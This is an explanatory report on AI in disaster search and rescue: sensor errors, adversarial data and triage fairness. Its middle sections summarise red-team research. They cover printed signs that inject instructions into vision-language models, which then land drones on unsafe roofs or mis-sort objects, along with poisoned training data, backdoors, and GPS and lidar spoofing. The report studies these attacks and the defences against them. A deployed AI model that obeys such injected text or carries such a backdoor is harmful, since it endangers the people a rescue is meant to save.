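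The label also has to stay distinct until it reaches the person who decides. Manzini and colleagues' full road-labelling scheme includes "Not Able To Determine" for roads hidden from view. After the two hurricanes, they used a simpler version that merged this label with the one for totally blocked, flooded or destroyed roads. The merged label is cautious for an ambulance driver choosing a route, but a manager sending out a repair crew could not use it to tell a collapsed road from an intact one hidden by trees.

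## What could deliberately false data do to a rescue?

Engineers call data adversarial when someone has made or altered it to mislead a system. Unlike smoke, a person trying to mislead a search can choose which place, moment and sensor to target. This makes the error rates a team measured beforehand unreliable. For example, a detector that raises false alarms at 1% of ordinary empty places may raise them at nearly every place where someone has left a convincing decoy.

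False data can hide a person, show one who isn't there, or put one in the wrong place. It can also make a dangerous route look safe or a safe one look blocked, or overwhelm responders with reports. Researchers have demonstrated several of these attacks on AI systems in laboratories and simulators. The documented incidents mostly involve fake pictures and interference with satellite navigation.

### Hiding a person

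A thermal detector learns what warm bodies usually look like, so changing the pattern of warmth can defeat it even if the body stays warm. According to *Infrared Invisible Clothing* (2022), older methods such as insulation and cooling usually can't hide a person completely, because breathing gives off heat. The researchers instead made clothes that changed the wearer's thermal pattern. Detectors missed the wearer from several angles but found a companion in ordinary clothes. A later design in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) defeated a widely used detector in 80% of indoor tests and 77% of outdoor tests.

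These figures may not apply to a drone 80 metres up, because the pattern could blur away at that distance. The person being hidden also has to wear the clothes, and a lost hiker wants to be found, so the method suits a fugitive or a soldier much better than someone trying to sabotage a rescue. Most casualties are at greater risk from darkness. In *AegisBench*, low light alone cut the share of people found to zero for all three types of detector.

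Printed patterns can fool software that uses colour cameras. But Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) point out in *CHAI* that attacks based on small changes to an image often fail in real-world conditions, and a moving drone adds distance and changing light.

These patterns target software, so a person watching the thermal video might still recognise a human shape. But teams use detectors so that nobody has to watch all the video. Someone could instead review a random sample of the frames in which the software found nothing, which would also reveal some people the software missed for ordinary reasons.

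### Inventing a person

A decoy needs much less technology. The DARPA contest uses manikins as casualties and rewards robots for reporting them, so software built for it is unlikely to reject a manikin that someone left in a building to waste searchers' time.

In the closest experiment, Burbano and colleagues tested CloudTrack, drone software that finds candidate objects and then uses a vision-language model to pick the one that matches a written description. The software had to find a Santa Cruz police patrol car. With GPT-4o as the model, it accepted a civilian car with a false label as the patrol car in 92% of images, and never did so without the label. The researchers added the label to the images digitally, so the test left out glare, folds and bad viewing angles.

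Even occasional decoys make a detection much less informative. Suppose a detector finds 90% of the people who are present and raises false alarms at 1% of empty places, and 1% of all places hold a person. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a detection is a person:

*(0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 48%*

Now suppose that any empty place has a 5% chance of containing a decoy, and that decoys fool the detector 90% of the time. The false alarm rate at empty places rises to 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.9, or 5.45%, and the chance becomes:

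*(0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.0545) = 14%*

The detector finds people as well as before, but 71% of its alarms now come from decoys and another 15% are ordinary mistakes, so only 14% come from real people. The 5% decoy rate is the least certain number in the calculation, because it is a guess about what other people intend. At a rate of 1%, 32% of alarms would come from real people, and at 0.1%, 45% would.

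A second sensor that decoys don't fool restores most of what the team has lost. Suppose the team adds a radar that detects breathing. It also finds 90% of people and raises false alarms at 1% of other places, including those with decoys, and its errors are independent of the detector's. In 1,000 places, the team can expect roughly these results:

| | No decoys | Decoys in 5% of empty places |
|---|---|---|
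| People present | 10 | 10 |
| People the detector reports | 9 | 9 |
| False alarms from the detector | 10 | 54 |
| Chance that an alarm is a person | 48% | 14% |
| Chance if the radar agrees | 99% | 94% |

If the decoys fooled the second sensor as often as the first, its agreement would raise the chance only from 14% to 17%. Colour and thermal cameras both respond to how something looks, so one good decoy might deceive both, but breathing is harder to imitate.

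### Why ignoring doubtful alarms costs lives

If each check takes ten minutes, one team needs more than ten hours to check all 63 alarms, compared with about three hours for the 19 there would have been without decoys. A commander might reasonably want to switch the detector off, but that would mean abandoning nine people it has correctly detected.

Checking only the places where both sensors agree is much faster, but it leaves out about one of those nine people, because the radar misses 10% of them. A place that the radar rejects has nearly a 2% chance of holding a person, compared with 1% at a place nobody has examined, so these places should go further down the list but stay on it. A rescue service that considers a miss 99 times as bad as a wasted check should still visit them eventually.

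An attacker can therefore do harm just by making a team distrust its alarms. Airline pilots already face this problem. *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026) describes false satellite signals that set off warnings to pull up when an aircraft is flying at a safe height. The president of an international pilots' federation told Hunt he feared that pilots would lose trust in critical safety systems as they got used to such warnings. This is his fear rather than a measured effect, but searchers who keep finding manikins could easily react the same way.

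### Putting a person in the wrong place

Jamming blocks a satellite navigation signal, while spoofing supplies a false one. In ERR News' *GPS interference across the Baltic region is eroding satellite navigation reliability*, the Estonian researcher Ivo Müürsepp compares jamming to "shouting over the real signal". A pilot can notice jamming because the drone usually loses its position, but a spoofed drone can keep filling in the search map without any obvious sign of a fault.

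In the missing-walker example, the original values were 0.6 for area A, 0.4 for B and 0.5 for detection. Suppose spoofing sends a drone over B while it reports that it is over A, and it finds nothing. The software treats A as searched and chooses B next. But the drone has searched B, so the correct values are now 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. Even if the navigation recovers before the next flight, that flight has a 12.5% chance of finding her in B, compared with 37.5% if it searched A.

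Spoofing can mislead a real aircraft's GPS receiver. TechSpot's *Norway spent 40 minutes convincing a helicopter's GPS it was flying* (2026) reports that organisers of Jammertest, an annual Norwegian exercise, fed a helicopter's GPS a false track for 40 minutes. This was a planned equipment test unconnected with any search.

Attackers can also mislead lidar, which robots often use where satellite signals are weak. They shine laser pulses at the sensor so it records surfaces that aren't there. In real-world tests on ground vehicles, *SLAMSpoof* (2025) produced position errors of more than 4.2 metres with three popular positioning methods. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) used a sensor rig similar to a mobile robot's and succeeded in nearly 100% of trials against three algorithms. But the attacker has to keep a laser pointed at the sensor, which would be difficult once a robot has crawled into the rubble.

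Inertial navigation is one defence against false satellite signals. It calculates position from the vehicle's own movements, so a false signal cannot affect it directly. But its errors grow with time, especially with the cheap motion sensors that small drones carry, so it is better at detecting a sudden jump in the reported satellite position than a slow drift.

A robot also has to use the extra sensor as a check. The rig in *D-SLAMSpoof* had a motion sensor, and at least one of the algorithms that failed combines such a sensor with lidar. Software that blends two sources may still be partly misled by the false one. A safer design compares them and stops adding sightings to the map when they disagree by more than a few metres. For drones, someone can also compare the video with known landmarks before marking an area as searched.

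Interference is common outside tests. A researcher quoted by Hunt says about 900 flights a day encounter it. In *Battle To Control GPS And Radio Signals Raises Civilian Safety Concerns*, Gaur reports a UN disarmament researcher's warning that interference can leave aid workers and emergency services unable to rely on navigation or communications.

In New Mexico, an air ambulance plane crashed into the Capitan Mountains at night after a military jamming exercise knocked out its GPS, according to Iowa Public Radio's *How GPS jamming and drones are creating new threats for civilian aviation* (2026). Investigators had not yet determined the cause of the fatal crash when Fox News' *NTSB report ties fatal air ambulance crash to GPS jamming exercise* appeared. The incident shows that rescuers can lose satellite navigation without being targeted, but it isn't a case of adversarial data, because the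 exercise blocked a signal and was not aimed at the plane.

### Signs that make a route look safe

A vision-language model can wrongly process words in a picture as instructions, which security researchers call prompt injection. An attacker can exploit this by putting a sign in front of the camera, without access to the robot's software.

Burbano and colleagues tested this with a drone that had to choose between two roofs in a simulator, one clear and the other covered with debris. Without a sign, the drone landed on the clear roof every time. After the researchers put a sign reading "Safe to land" on the other roof, it landed among the debris in 92% of runs. They also tested photographs and a small robot car, which should have stopped because another vehicle was in its way. With GPT-4o, the success rates were:

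| Task | No sign | With sign |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the unsafe roof in still images | 0% | 73% |
| Landing on the unsafe roof in the simulator | 0% | 92% |
| Telling the real robot car to drive on, with the sign on the obstacle | 4% | 88% |
| Telling the real robot car to drive on, with the sign beside the route | 4% | 93% |

GPT-4o's explanations for telling the car to proceed are disturbing because they give the sign as the reason while also mentioning that the car could hit something.

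The attacker in these tests had considerable advantages, such as knowing the robot's task and standing instructions and being able to try out signs on the same model beforehand. In the roof images, plain black-and-white signs worked only about a quarter of the time. A real drone could also measure a roof with lidar before landing, and a sign would not change that measurement.

Notes on paper can also mislead the models that plan a robot's actions. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, photographed a table of plastic fruit and vegetables and asked models to plan how a robot arm should sort them. Each photograph included one of 20 misleading notes or a harmless one. The misleading notes succeeded in 27% of trials with GPT-4o, 29% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5% with Qwen3-VL-32B. Clearer orders did not help. With Gemini, the notes succeeded in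 41% of trials when the researchers spelled out the sorting rule in full and 21% when they named only the destination. More detailed orders from a commander may therefore give a rescue robot no extra protection.

*Devil in the Lens* (2026) tested tasks closer to a rescue. The researchers placed printed text in real indoor scenes, photographed it through smart glasses, and asked twelve models questions about the scenes, including which way the exit was and whether some stairs were safe. A large Qwen model gave the attacker's answer to both questions every time, while three other models never gave it when asked about the exit. Across all the tasks, the large Qwen model gave the attacker's answer 67% of the time at 1 metre and 29% at 2.5 metres, so a drone high above a site may not be able to read a small notice.

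One Qwen model was the most resistant in the sorting test, but another was the most vulnerable in the smart-glasses test, so a rescue service can't infer much from a maker's name or from one published test. None of the experiments involved a casualty, either. Newer models may resist these signs better, but greater ability alone doesn't protect a model, since the larger models in *Devil in the Lens* were generally easier to mislead.

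Samarakoon and colleagues also compared three defences:

- An added instruction to ignore text in the scene stopped between 75% and 100% of attacks, depending on the model.
- A two-stage check stopped between 85% and 100%.
- Masking all text before the model received the image stopped every attack.

Masking all text would hide useful messages in a disaster. Rescue teams write on buildings to record what they have searched, and trapped people may write "help" on a roof. *Devil in the Lens* proposes blurring only text that another model judges suspicious, which cut the large Qwen model's errors about the exit from 100% to about 12%. But a genuine "Stairs unsafe" sign can have the same wording as a false one, so a filter that reads only the words cannot tell them apart. The robot's software should treat either sign as a claim to check with another sensor or a person.

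The models' explanations could also help operators catch attacks. When an attack succeeded in the sorting test, the model's explanation mentioned the note 99.9% of the time. Software could therefore hold any plan that cites a sign until an operator checks it, although an operator with twenty such plans waiting may not check them carefully.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also act long before the disaster by adding false examples to a system's training data. If someone labelled enough images of people as empty ground, a detector would learn to miss similar people. A backdoor is harder to notice because the system behaves normally until a particular pattern appears. Samarakoon and colleagues cite TrojanRobot, a 2024 attack that put a backdoor triggered by physical patterns into software for robot arms. Moving objects with an arm is a very different task from finding casualties,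 so TrojanRobot shows only that the method can work on robots.

Ordinary accuracy tests give little protection against a backdoor, since the test images almost certainly don't contain the trigger. Developers can do more by recording where each image came from, limiting who can change the labels and comparing each new copy of a dataset with the original. Many don't check closely even for honest mistakes, such as the copied test images in the repackaged set of mountain-search photographs. A rescue service can also test a detector on images it has collected and never shared, which would catch a general loss of accuracy but still miss a rare trigger.

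### False reports and synthetic images

The clearest documented case of a fake image misleading a search began in April 2026, when a two-year-old wolf called Neukgu escaped from a zoo in Daejeon, South Korea. Within hours, a man had used AI to make a picture of the wolf trotting through a crossroads. Fire officials set up a command post at a nearby primary school and widened the search after receiving the picture, according to the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo's report *탈출 늑대 ‘늑구’ 쫓는데 AI 사진 제보…수색·보도까지 흔들*. The city also sent residents a safety alert. PetaPixel's *Man Arrested Over AI Image of Wolf That Escaped From Korean Zoo* (2026) notes that it was unclear whether the man had sent the picture to the authorities himself or only posted it online.

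Police said the picture had delayed the wolf's capture by "as many as nine days", according to The Straits Times' *South Korea arrests man for spreading AI-generated image of escaped wolf*. The wolf was only free for nine days, so the figure is at best an upper limit. Searchers also saw him several times but failed to catch him. Another tip from the public, about a sighting in a park, finally led them to him. If they had stopped taking tips after the fake, the search might have lasted even longer.

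Searchers in Daejeon had drones and thermal cameras, but the fake picture misled the people directing the search, not the software. Sending a drone to the crossroads first would have taken less effort than moving a command post. But an empty street would not have exposed the fake, because a real wolf could have left before the drone arrived. The picture itself held better clues, since the stop line, road markings and lettering on a signpost did not match the real crossroads.

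The authorities received about 100 reports, many of them mistaken or based on fake pictures. One team spending ten minutes on each would need almost 17 hours. Software could rank the reports, but if it favoured images that show the target clearly, it could put fakes above real sightings, because a frightened witness may send a dark, blurred photograph and a synthetic image can be made very sharp.

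After the earthquakes in Venezuela in June 2026, a video of the 2011 tsunami in Japan circulated in the disaster area as a warning about the coast at La Guaira, according to la diaria's *Terremoto en Venezuela*. Some residents left the coast during the first hours of rescue work there. The footage was real, so tests for AI-generated images would not have flagged it, and fact-checkers had to establish where and when it was filmed.

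Watermarks exposed some of the synthetic pictures. A supposed photograph of a ruined building in Acarigua contained SynthID, an invisible mark that Google adds to images from its AI tools. RTVE's *La IA para desinformar sobre los terremotos en Venezuela* (2026) describes similar checks on other images. A watermark is strong evidence that an image is synthetic, but an image without one may still be synthetic because not every tool adds a mark that a checker can read.

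One of the fake images appeared in a post that users shared more than 2,000 times. A program that estimated need by counting posts would treat each share as a separate witness report, even though they all came from one picture. Software that uses public reports should group copies of an image and count them once.

People can also falsely report that someone is alive. A month after the earthquakes, people posted that rescuers had found three survivors at a housing complex in La Guaira. Relatives of missing people rushed to the site before the civil protection agency denied the story, as BSS's *Fake news about quake victims gives Venezuelans false hope* (2026) reports. The rumour did not delay a rescue because none was under way, but the same claim in the first three days might have drawn a digging crew away from someone still alive.

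Hoax distress calls are a much older form of the same problem. Coastguards can rarely risk ignoring one, though they can take bearings on the radio signal from two places and compare them with the position the caller gives. In rubble, a robot that hears a voice can ask a question, which a simple recording won't answer. Silence doesn't prove that the voice was fake, since an injured person may be deaf, unconscious or unable to speak the robot's language.

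### Who would do this?

Armed forces have the strongest reasons to falsify data and the best equipment for doing it. They already jam and spoof navigation signals to stop drones, and the same interference affects rescuers in the area. An army might also want to keep rescuers away from one side's wounded, or lure them to a particular place. A fugitive might want to avoid a search drone, and thieves might use a false evacuation warning to empty a neighbourhood.

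People can mislead a rescue service without a plan or any knowledge of how a detector works. The man in Daejeon told police he had made the wolf picture "just for fun". Jain reports in *Italian firefighters spend 2 days looking for python* that a nine-year-old boy used AI to add a snake to a photograph of a toilet. Adults believed him and called the fire service, and firefighters and forest rangers spent 48 hours looking for the snake. For a civilian rescue service, false reports like these are a much more immediate threat than a laser aimed at a robot.

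The incidents above misled people or disrupted satellite navigation, but none is a documented attack on a rescue robot's AI during a real operation. The lack of documented attacks is only weak evidence that they are rare, because few rescue teams have used AI to set priorities and a successful attack might look like an ordinary mistake. A crew that finds a manikin in the rubble may assume it came from a shop, and a team whose drone missed someone will probably assume that trees hid the person. Rescue services could learn more by keeping the raw sensor data from serious errors and recording what crews found at the site.

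## Who should be rescued first, and can that rule be programmed?

Even if every sensor worked and nobody tampered with the data, a rescue team would still have to decide whom to help first. Anyone who writes software to advise the team has to make the same decision, usually months earlier. Humanitarian organisations have a rule that excludes many bad reasons for preferring one person to another, but it doesn't give programmers a formula for setting priorities.

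### The four principles

The rule comes from the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement, which adopted seven Fundamental Principles in 1965. OCHA (2023), the UN office that coordinates humanitarian aid, traces its own four principles to that list. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) publishes the current wording, and in the ICRC's *Our Fundamental Principles* the four amount to this:

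- **Humanity:** prevent and relieve suffering wherever it occurs, protect life and health, and respect the human being.
- **Impartiality:** make no distinction by nationality, race, religion, class or political opinion. Need alone guides the work, and the most urgent cases come first.
- **Neutrality:** take no side in a conflict, or in political, racial, religious or ideological disputes.
- **Independence:** keep enough autonomy from governments to be able to follow the other principles.

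The UN General Assembly adopted humanity, neutrality and impartiality as guiding principles for humanitarian assistance in 1991, in resolution 46/182. It recognised independence in 2003, in resolution 58/114, *Strengthening of the coordination of emergency humanitarian assistance of the United Nations*, defining it as keeping humanitarian aims separate from anyone's political, economic or military aims. Humanity and impartiality bear directly on the order of rescue, while neutrality and independence mostly concern who controls the robots and their data.

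In his commentary on the principles, the ICRC lawyer Jean Pictet points out that impartiality combines a ban on discrimination with a requirement that aid be proportionate to need. The ban came first, in the first Geneva Convention of 1864, which required armies to care for wounded soldiers of any nation. Proportionality came some 75 years later, according to the journal Alternatives Humanitaires.

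The ICRC's commentary *The Fundamental Principles of the Red Cross and Red Crescent* (1996) makes the most urgent suffering "the sole criterion for priority". Under the commentary's rule, even a guilty person who is badly wounded should receive care before an innocent person with slight injuries.

Deleting everything personal from the data to try to guarantee impartiality would be a mistake. The ICRC accepts distinctions that have a humanitarian reason, such as requesting extra blankets for detainees who tolerate cold less well because of their age or health. Age may therefore count when it changes what someone needs, and software that can't tell a child from an adult may underestimate how quickly the child is getting cold.

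### Three people or one

Take a damaged hospital with four people trapped on two wards. A ground robot guides the only medical crew through the building, so the crew can reach one ward first and the other an hour later. Assume that these are their chances of survival:

| | If the crew comes first | If the crew comes second |
|---|---|---|
| Each of three people on the east ward | 80% | 50% |
| One woman on the west ward | 60% | 0% |

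If the crew goes east first, 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 people survive on average, and the woman dies. If it goes west first, the average is 0.6 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.1. The software's advice depends on its objective:

| Objective | First ward | Average survivors | Woman's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most lives saved | East | 2.4 | 0% |
| Most urgent first | West | 2.1 | 60% |
| Equal chances, by tossing a coin | Either | 2.25 | 30% |
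| Equal coverage of areas | The ward with fewer visits so far | 2.1 or 2.4 | 60% or 0% |

The ICRC's commentary supports sending the crew west, because the woman's need is the most urgent. But the principle of humanity includes protecting life, and sending the crew east would protect more lives. Helping the greatest number is also the usual aim of triage, as Rigal and Pons note in an article on Napoleon's surgeon Baron Larrey.

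A program that ranked people by urgency alone would also make absurd choices. If the woman had a 1% chance of survival even with immediate care, it would still send the crew to her first because she would die soonest. Triage systems avoid this by giving the lowest priority to people who are expected to die, which means they already interpret need partly as the ability to benefit from help. *The Fundamental Principles of the Red Cross (III)* (1979), an instalment of Pictet's commentary, mentions doctors who treated only patients with a chance of survival, but it neither condemns them nor makes their practice a rule.

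A programmer told to "give everyone an equal chance" has to ask whether that means an equal chance of being reached first, of being drawn in a lottery, or of surviving. A coin toss gives all four people a 50% chance that the crew comes to them first. If each person has a ticket in a draw instead, the east ward wins three times out of four, because it holds three of the tickets. Neither method makes their chances of survival equal. To do that, the software would have to send the crew west about 89% of the time, which would give everyone a 53% chance of surviving.

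Equal coverage takes no account of casualties, so it is a poor objective once the team knows where people are. It is reasonable early in a search, when the team knows little about any area and wants to avoid leaving one until last.

The objectives conflict less often than this case might suggest. If the three people on the east ward had a 65% chance of surviving the wait instead of 50%, going west first would save 2.55 people on average and be the best choice for both urgency and lives saved. Going west first saves more people once that chance exceeds 60%, so the choice depends on a difference of ten percentage points in an estimate that no robot has shown it can make. The DARPA contest scored urgency categories and vital signs, not chances of survival. In practice, an error in the estimate could easily matter more than the moral theory behind the objective.

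### A fair route for a rescue drone

A version of the same problem arises before a search drone has found anyone, because its route determines who has a chance of being seen. Brandão, Jirotka and colleagues (2020) simulated this for Oxford, England, in *Fair navigation planning*. Their drone takes off from a city-centre fire station after a disaster, flies a limited distance and returns to recharge. It uses census data to head for densely populated areas.

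The obvious plan is for the drone to search the area around Oxford's station thoroughly, because many people live there, most of them students. More than half of the people on the drone's route were aged 20 to 24, compared with about 15% in the city as a whole. Older people live further out and are more scattered, and they may be less able to wait. Nobody programmed the drone to prefer the young. Brandão and colleagues call this result indirect discrimination, meaning a policy that doesn't target any group but has worse effects on one.

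They then collected definitions of fairness from philosophy and machine learning and translated them into instructions for a route planner. A made-up city with 8,000 younger and 2,000 older people shows how much the definitions differ. The drone has time for one of three routes:

| Route | Younger people found | Older people found | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 60% | 10% | 5,000 |
| Mixed | 40% | 30% | 3,800 |
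| Outer | 25% | 25% | 2,500 |

- **Demographic parity** means that every group has the same chance of being found. Only the outer route achieves it.
- **Rawlsian fairness**, after the philosopher John Rawls, makes the lowest group's chance as high as possible. That is 30%, on the mixed route.
- **Sufficientarian fairness** guarantees each group a minimum. If the minimum is 10%, all three routes qualify, and the planner can take the centre route because it finds the most people.
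- **Prioritarian fairness** gives more weight to improvements for those who are worse off. One way is to add up the square roots of the groups' chances, which gives 1.09 for the centre route, 1.18 for the mixed and 1.00 for the outer.
- **Affirmative action** means that someone specifies the mix of people the drone should find. If one in five should be older, the planner takes the outer route.

Each of these definitions has serious defenders, and between them they justify every route in the table. The outer route looks the worst, since both groups would do better on the mixed one. Brandão and colleagues had a similar result in their simulation, where the robot found fewer men and fewer women on a route chosen to find equal numbers of each than on a route based on the city's actual proportions.

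Their main experiment used demographic parity for age. The planner measured unfairness as how far the ages of the people on the route differed from those of everyone in Oxford, with zero for an exact match. It then searched for routes where finding more people would increase unfairness and reducing unfairness would mean finding fewer people. A person would choose one route from this set, called a Pareto front.

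On these routes, between 17% and 22% of the people found were aged 20 to 24, close to the city's 15%, but none reached exact parity. Each reduction in unfairness along the front meant finding fewer people. Brandão and colleagues plot that loss as a curve and don't put a number on it. But the least fair route on the front, which found about 33,000 people, still found slightly more than the thorough search of the centre, and its age mix was much closer to the city's. Switching from the thorough search to this route therefore made the drone fairer without finding fewer people, and only further gains in fairness reduced the number found. The comparison slightly favours the planner, which could go wherever people lived, while the thorough search was confined to about one square kilometre.

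Standard route planners can't optimise this kind of fairness directly. They add up a fixed score for each step, but whether flying over a student hall makes a route less fair depends on whom the drone has already found. The team instead used an evolutionary algorithm, which improves a population of candidate routes but can't guarantee the best one. When they adapted the problem for a standard planner by scoring each map square separately and adding the scores, unfairness doubled. They warn that such a method could also avoid minority neighbourhoods, because each one differs from the city's average. Even if a planner is mathematically guaranteed to find the route with the best total score, that route may therefore be unfair.

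"Found" here counts the people who live along the route according to the census, so the simulation leaves out collapsed buildings, missed detections and the difference between night and day. These omissions affect the choice of objective as well as the numbers. If only the student quarter had collapsed, parity by age would send the drone away from the people who needed it. If older people everywhere were in more danger, parity would find too few of them, because it would find them only in proportion to their numbers. Brandão and colleagues acknowledge that disaster ethics gives priority to those most at risk, and they chose parity to guide the discussion. Parity works better as a check on a plan than as its goal. When the people on a route differ greatly from the city's population, someone should have to explain why.

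### How groups lose out when no rule names them

Such a bias can enter through the detector as well as the route. Brandão and colleagues cite research showing that pedestrian detectors of the kind used in self-driving cars miss children considerably more often than adults. A drone's detector may not have the same gap, but a rescue service can test for one.

An unmeasured gap between detection rates for adults and children would distort the search map just as unnoticed smoke does. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a child is in a damaged school, and the software assumes a 90% chance of detection, based on tests on adults. If a search finds no one, the software lowers the 50% to 9%, but if the detector finds only 70% of children, the correct figure is 23%. The detector is more likely to miss the child, and the software is then less likely to send anyone back. Entering a separate detection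 rate for children would correct this, but only if the team knows it is looking for a child.

Data from phones could cause a similar error on a larger scale. Two districts might each have 1,000 people in need, of whom 80% have a working phone in the first and 40% in the second. Software that estimates need by counting calls or signals would count 800 people in the first district and 400 in the second, and send twice as much help to the first. Planners who know what share of people have working phones can divide by it to recover the true figures. After a disaster they may not know, because the worst damage can also bring down the phone masts. A district without any signal would then rank last, even though it might have been hit hardest. Treating silence as missing data, as in a search through smoke, would at least keep the district on the list.

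Bias from access is harder to judge, because distance is a legitimate consideration. A crew that spends an hour driving to one casualty might have treated three nearby in that time, so some ranking rules divide urgency by travel time, which can save lives. But the same districts are far from the fire station every time. If they are also poorer, or home to a minority, their residents will wait longest in every disaster, even though each decision was reasonable. The remedy may lie outside the ranking software, since moving the drones' base or opening a second one can shorten the wait without making anyone pass by a nearby casualty.

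A rescue service can check for unequal treatment without recording anyone's age or ethnicity. Brandão (2020), in a workshop paper also called *Fair navigation planning*, suggests applying fairness to locations when data about people are hard to obtain. The service could log how long each district waited for its first search and compare that with the damage there. The log wouldn't show unequal treatment within a district, such as between children and adults in the same building.

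### DARPA's attempt to copy trusted people

In March 2022, DARPA announced In the Moment, a programme based on the assumption that experienced leaders may make different choices in the same situation and that there is often no single right answer. Its aim is to identify how a trusted person decides and build software that decides in a similar way, rather than requiring somebody to state what they want from it. The programme's first subject was battlefield triage.

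According to Defence Connect's *DARPA developing medical response artificial intelligence*, Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology were to measure the characteristics of human decision-makers, Kitware and Parallax were to build software that matches those characteristics, and CACI was to run the evaluation. In *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, the programme's manager, Turek (2024), describes an alignment score that measures how closely the software matches the key attributes of trusted people. He defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision to the software.

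*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) presents triage scenarios with choices that reflect a high or low value of a decision-making attribute. The six attributes, drawn partly from interviews with triage experts, are following protocol, fairness, avoiding risk, continuing to care for current patients, moral desert (what people deserve) and utilitarianism. A related study, *DecisionFlow* (2025), tests language models with each attribute set high and then low, so a model has to be able to imitate both fair and unfair decision-makers.

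That makes sense as a test of whether people can steer a model, but software that matches a person perfectly can also copy a preference that a humanitarian organisation would have to reject. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), the patients are a thief and a less seriously injured person who tried to stop him. With no special instructions, the model treated the thief first because of his injuries. When its instructions gave moral desert a high value, it treated the other patient first and cited his greater "moral merit". The model did what it was supposed to do in the demonstration, but its choice is almost exactly what the ICRC's example of the guilty and the innocent forbids.

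Willingness to delegate doesn't show that triage software is fair, because a medic who thinks thieves should wait for treatment may be more willing to hand decisions to software that agrees. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* reports that the first phase raised both trust and willingness to delegate in medical triage scenarios. Kitware built some of the software. Even if the result holds up, it concerns the attitudes of the people delegating and doesn't show that more casualties would survive or that the software would treat them fairly.

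The programme's plans have also changed. ExecutiveBiz's *DARPA Selects Teams to Develop Decision Making Algorithms* (2023) describes a phase on small units, followed by one on mass-casualty events, which would have been much closer to an earthquake. By Kitware's account, the phase that began in April 2025 moved the work into cybersecurity instead. It also aims at decisions with no human in the loop and software that has to balance several conflicting attributes at once. Real triage involves many such conflicts, but the scenarios in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* test one attribute at a time.

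### What disagreement between clinicians means

According to DARPA, Turek has described difficult decisions as those on which trusted decision-makers disagree because no correct answer exists. Clinicians can also disagree because one of them has made a mistake, and software should handle these two kinds of disagreement differently.

Most research on triage measures mistakes. The studies that Wisnesky and colleagues reviewed, for example, measure accuracy against a reference answer, so a responder who gives a different answer counts as wrong. Such studies can't show how often good clinicians who agreed on the facts would still disagree about priorities. Researchers could test this by giving clinicians the hospital case with the survival chances already filled in. Any remaining differences would mostly reflect values, and averaging them would hide the dilemma.

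Suppose ten medics saw that case, and six went east and four went west. Software that learned to follow the majority would go east every time. Across many disasters, people in the woman's position would go from a 40% chance of being helped first to no chance. Triage would be more consistent, but only because the same kind of person would always be helped second. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the six medics were right, and being in the majority doesn't prove that they were.

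### Written rules against human judgement

The ICRC's 1996 commentary partly supports the case for explicit rules. It calls for the "depersonalization" of humanitarian work and for decisions based on facts alone, and its example of a breach is a staff member who gives a friend better treatment. Software doesn't favor friends or get tired, and it applies the same threshold to the twentieth casualty as to the first. People can also inspect a written rule before a disaster and run it on a map, as Brandão and colleagues did in Oxford. Their simulation exposed a bias that a human dispatcher might have repeated for years without anyone noticing.

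This argument works only for rules that people can read, such as a formula that adds up survival chances. It doesn't work for a language model with fairness set to "high", because nobody can tell from that word what the model would do with the four people in the hospital.

Critics of programmed triage can point to unforeseen cases. One of the three people on the east ward might be a surgeon with a broken leg who could help treat the others once she was free. A rule based on individual need would give her no priority, because her need is no greater than theirs, but reaching her first might save more of them. It is unclear whether a programmer should add an exception for surgeons, because it could easily become a general preference for useful people. A medic can decide to rescue her first in a single case without creating a policy.

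Critics of a programmed rule can also object that nobody is accountable for a program's choice. *The Fundamental Principles of the Red Cross (III)* leaves the choice between patients to "the individual responsible", who should make it after deep reflection. This strongly supports having a named person responsible for every order of rescue, but gives less support to making the whole decision on the spot, since a medic with twenty casualties has no time for deep reflection. A rescue service could decide before a disaster how much extra risk to a larger group it would accept to give the most urgent person a chance, publish the decision and name whoever approved it.

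The software could calculate the order of rescue under more than one objective. If the orders are the same, it can recommend that order. If they differ, as in the hospital, it can show the crew's leader that going east saves 0.3 more people on average but leaves the woman no chance, and that the answer would change if the three could safely wait a little longer. A medic who knows that might first ask the robot to check on the three again.

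## What do neutrality, independence and privacy forbid?

A thermal detector finds a person the same way whether that person is a trapped resident, a fugitive or a soldier. What happens to the person next depends on who receives the detection. Neutrality and independence limit who else may use the data from a rescue team's drones and who may decide where the drones fly.

Suppose an aid team films a shelled town to find the wounded, and the video also shows a mortar crew behind the school. If the team gives the video to the opposing army, it has helped one side in the fighting, even if it didn't intend to. Storing the video on a server that the army can read may have the same effect. The team loses its independence before it shares any video if the army lends it the drone and chooses the route, because the army can then turn the search for the wounded into a patrol.

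After an earthquake, the police might ask for the same team's footage to identify looters. Neutrality doesn't clearly forbid sharing it, since looters are not a side in a war. But some survivors will hide from a drone if they think the police are using it. If one in five hides, the average chance of detecting a survivor falls from 50% to 40%, and the additional people missed are all people who fear the police, such as migrants without papers.

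### Rescue and border control in the Mediterranean

Frontex, the EU's border agency, flies planes and drones over the central Mediterranean to look for migrants' boats. It isn't a humanitarian organisation, so the humanitarian principles don't bind it, but the law of the sea still matters. According to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Border and Coast Guard Agency (Frontex) complies*, EU states must help anyone in distress at sea, regardless of nationality or legal status. This duty also binds Frontex in joint operations with those states, and Frontex follows it as guidance on its other surveillance flights.

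Frontex's *Search and rescue* explains that the sea is divided into regions, each with a national rescue coordination centre. Anyone who finds a boat in distress must alert the centre responsible, which decides whom to send. Libya runs one of these centres, but the 1979 convention on maritime search and rescue defines a rescue as including delivery to a place of safety. *Frontex withholds details about people in distress* (2026) cites a 2012 ruling of the European Court of Human Rights against returning people to Libya, because it is not safe. Which ship arrives first can therefore determine whether the people in distress reach safety.

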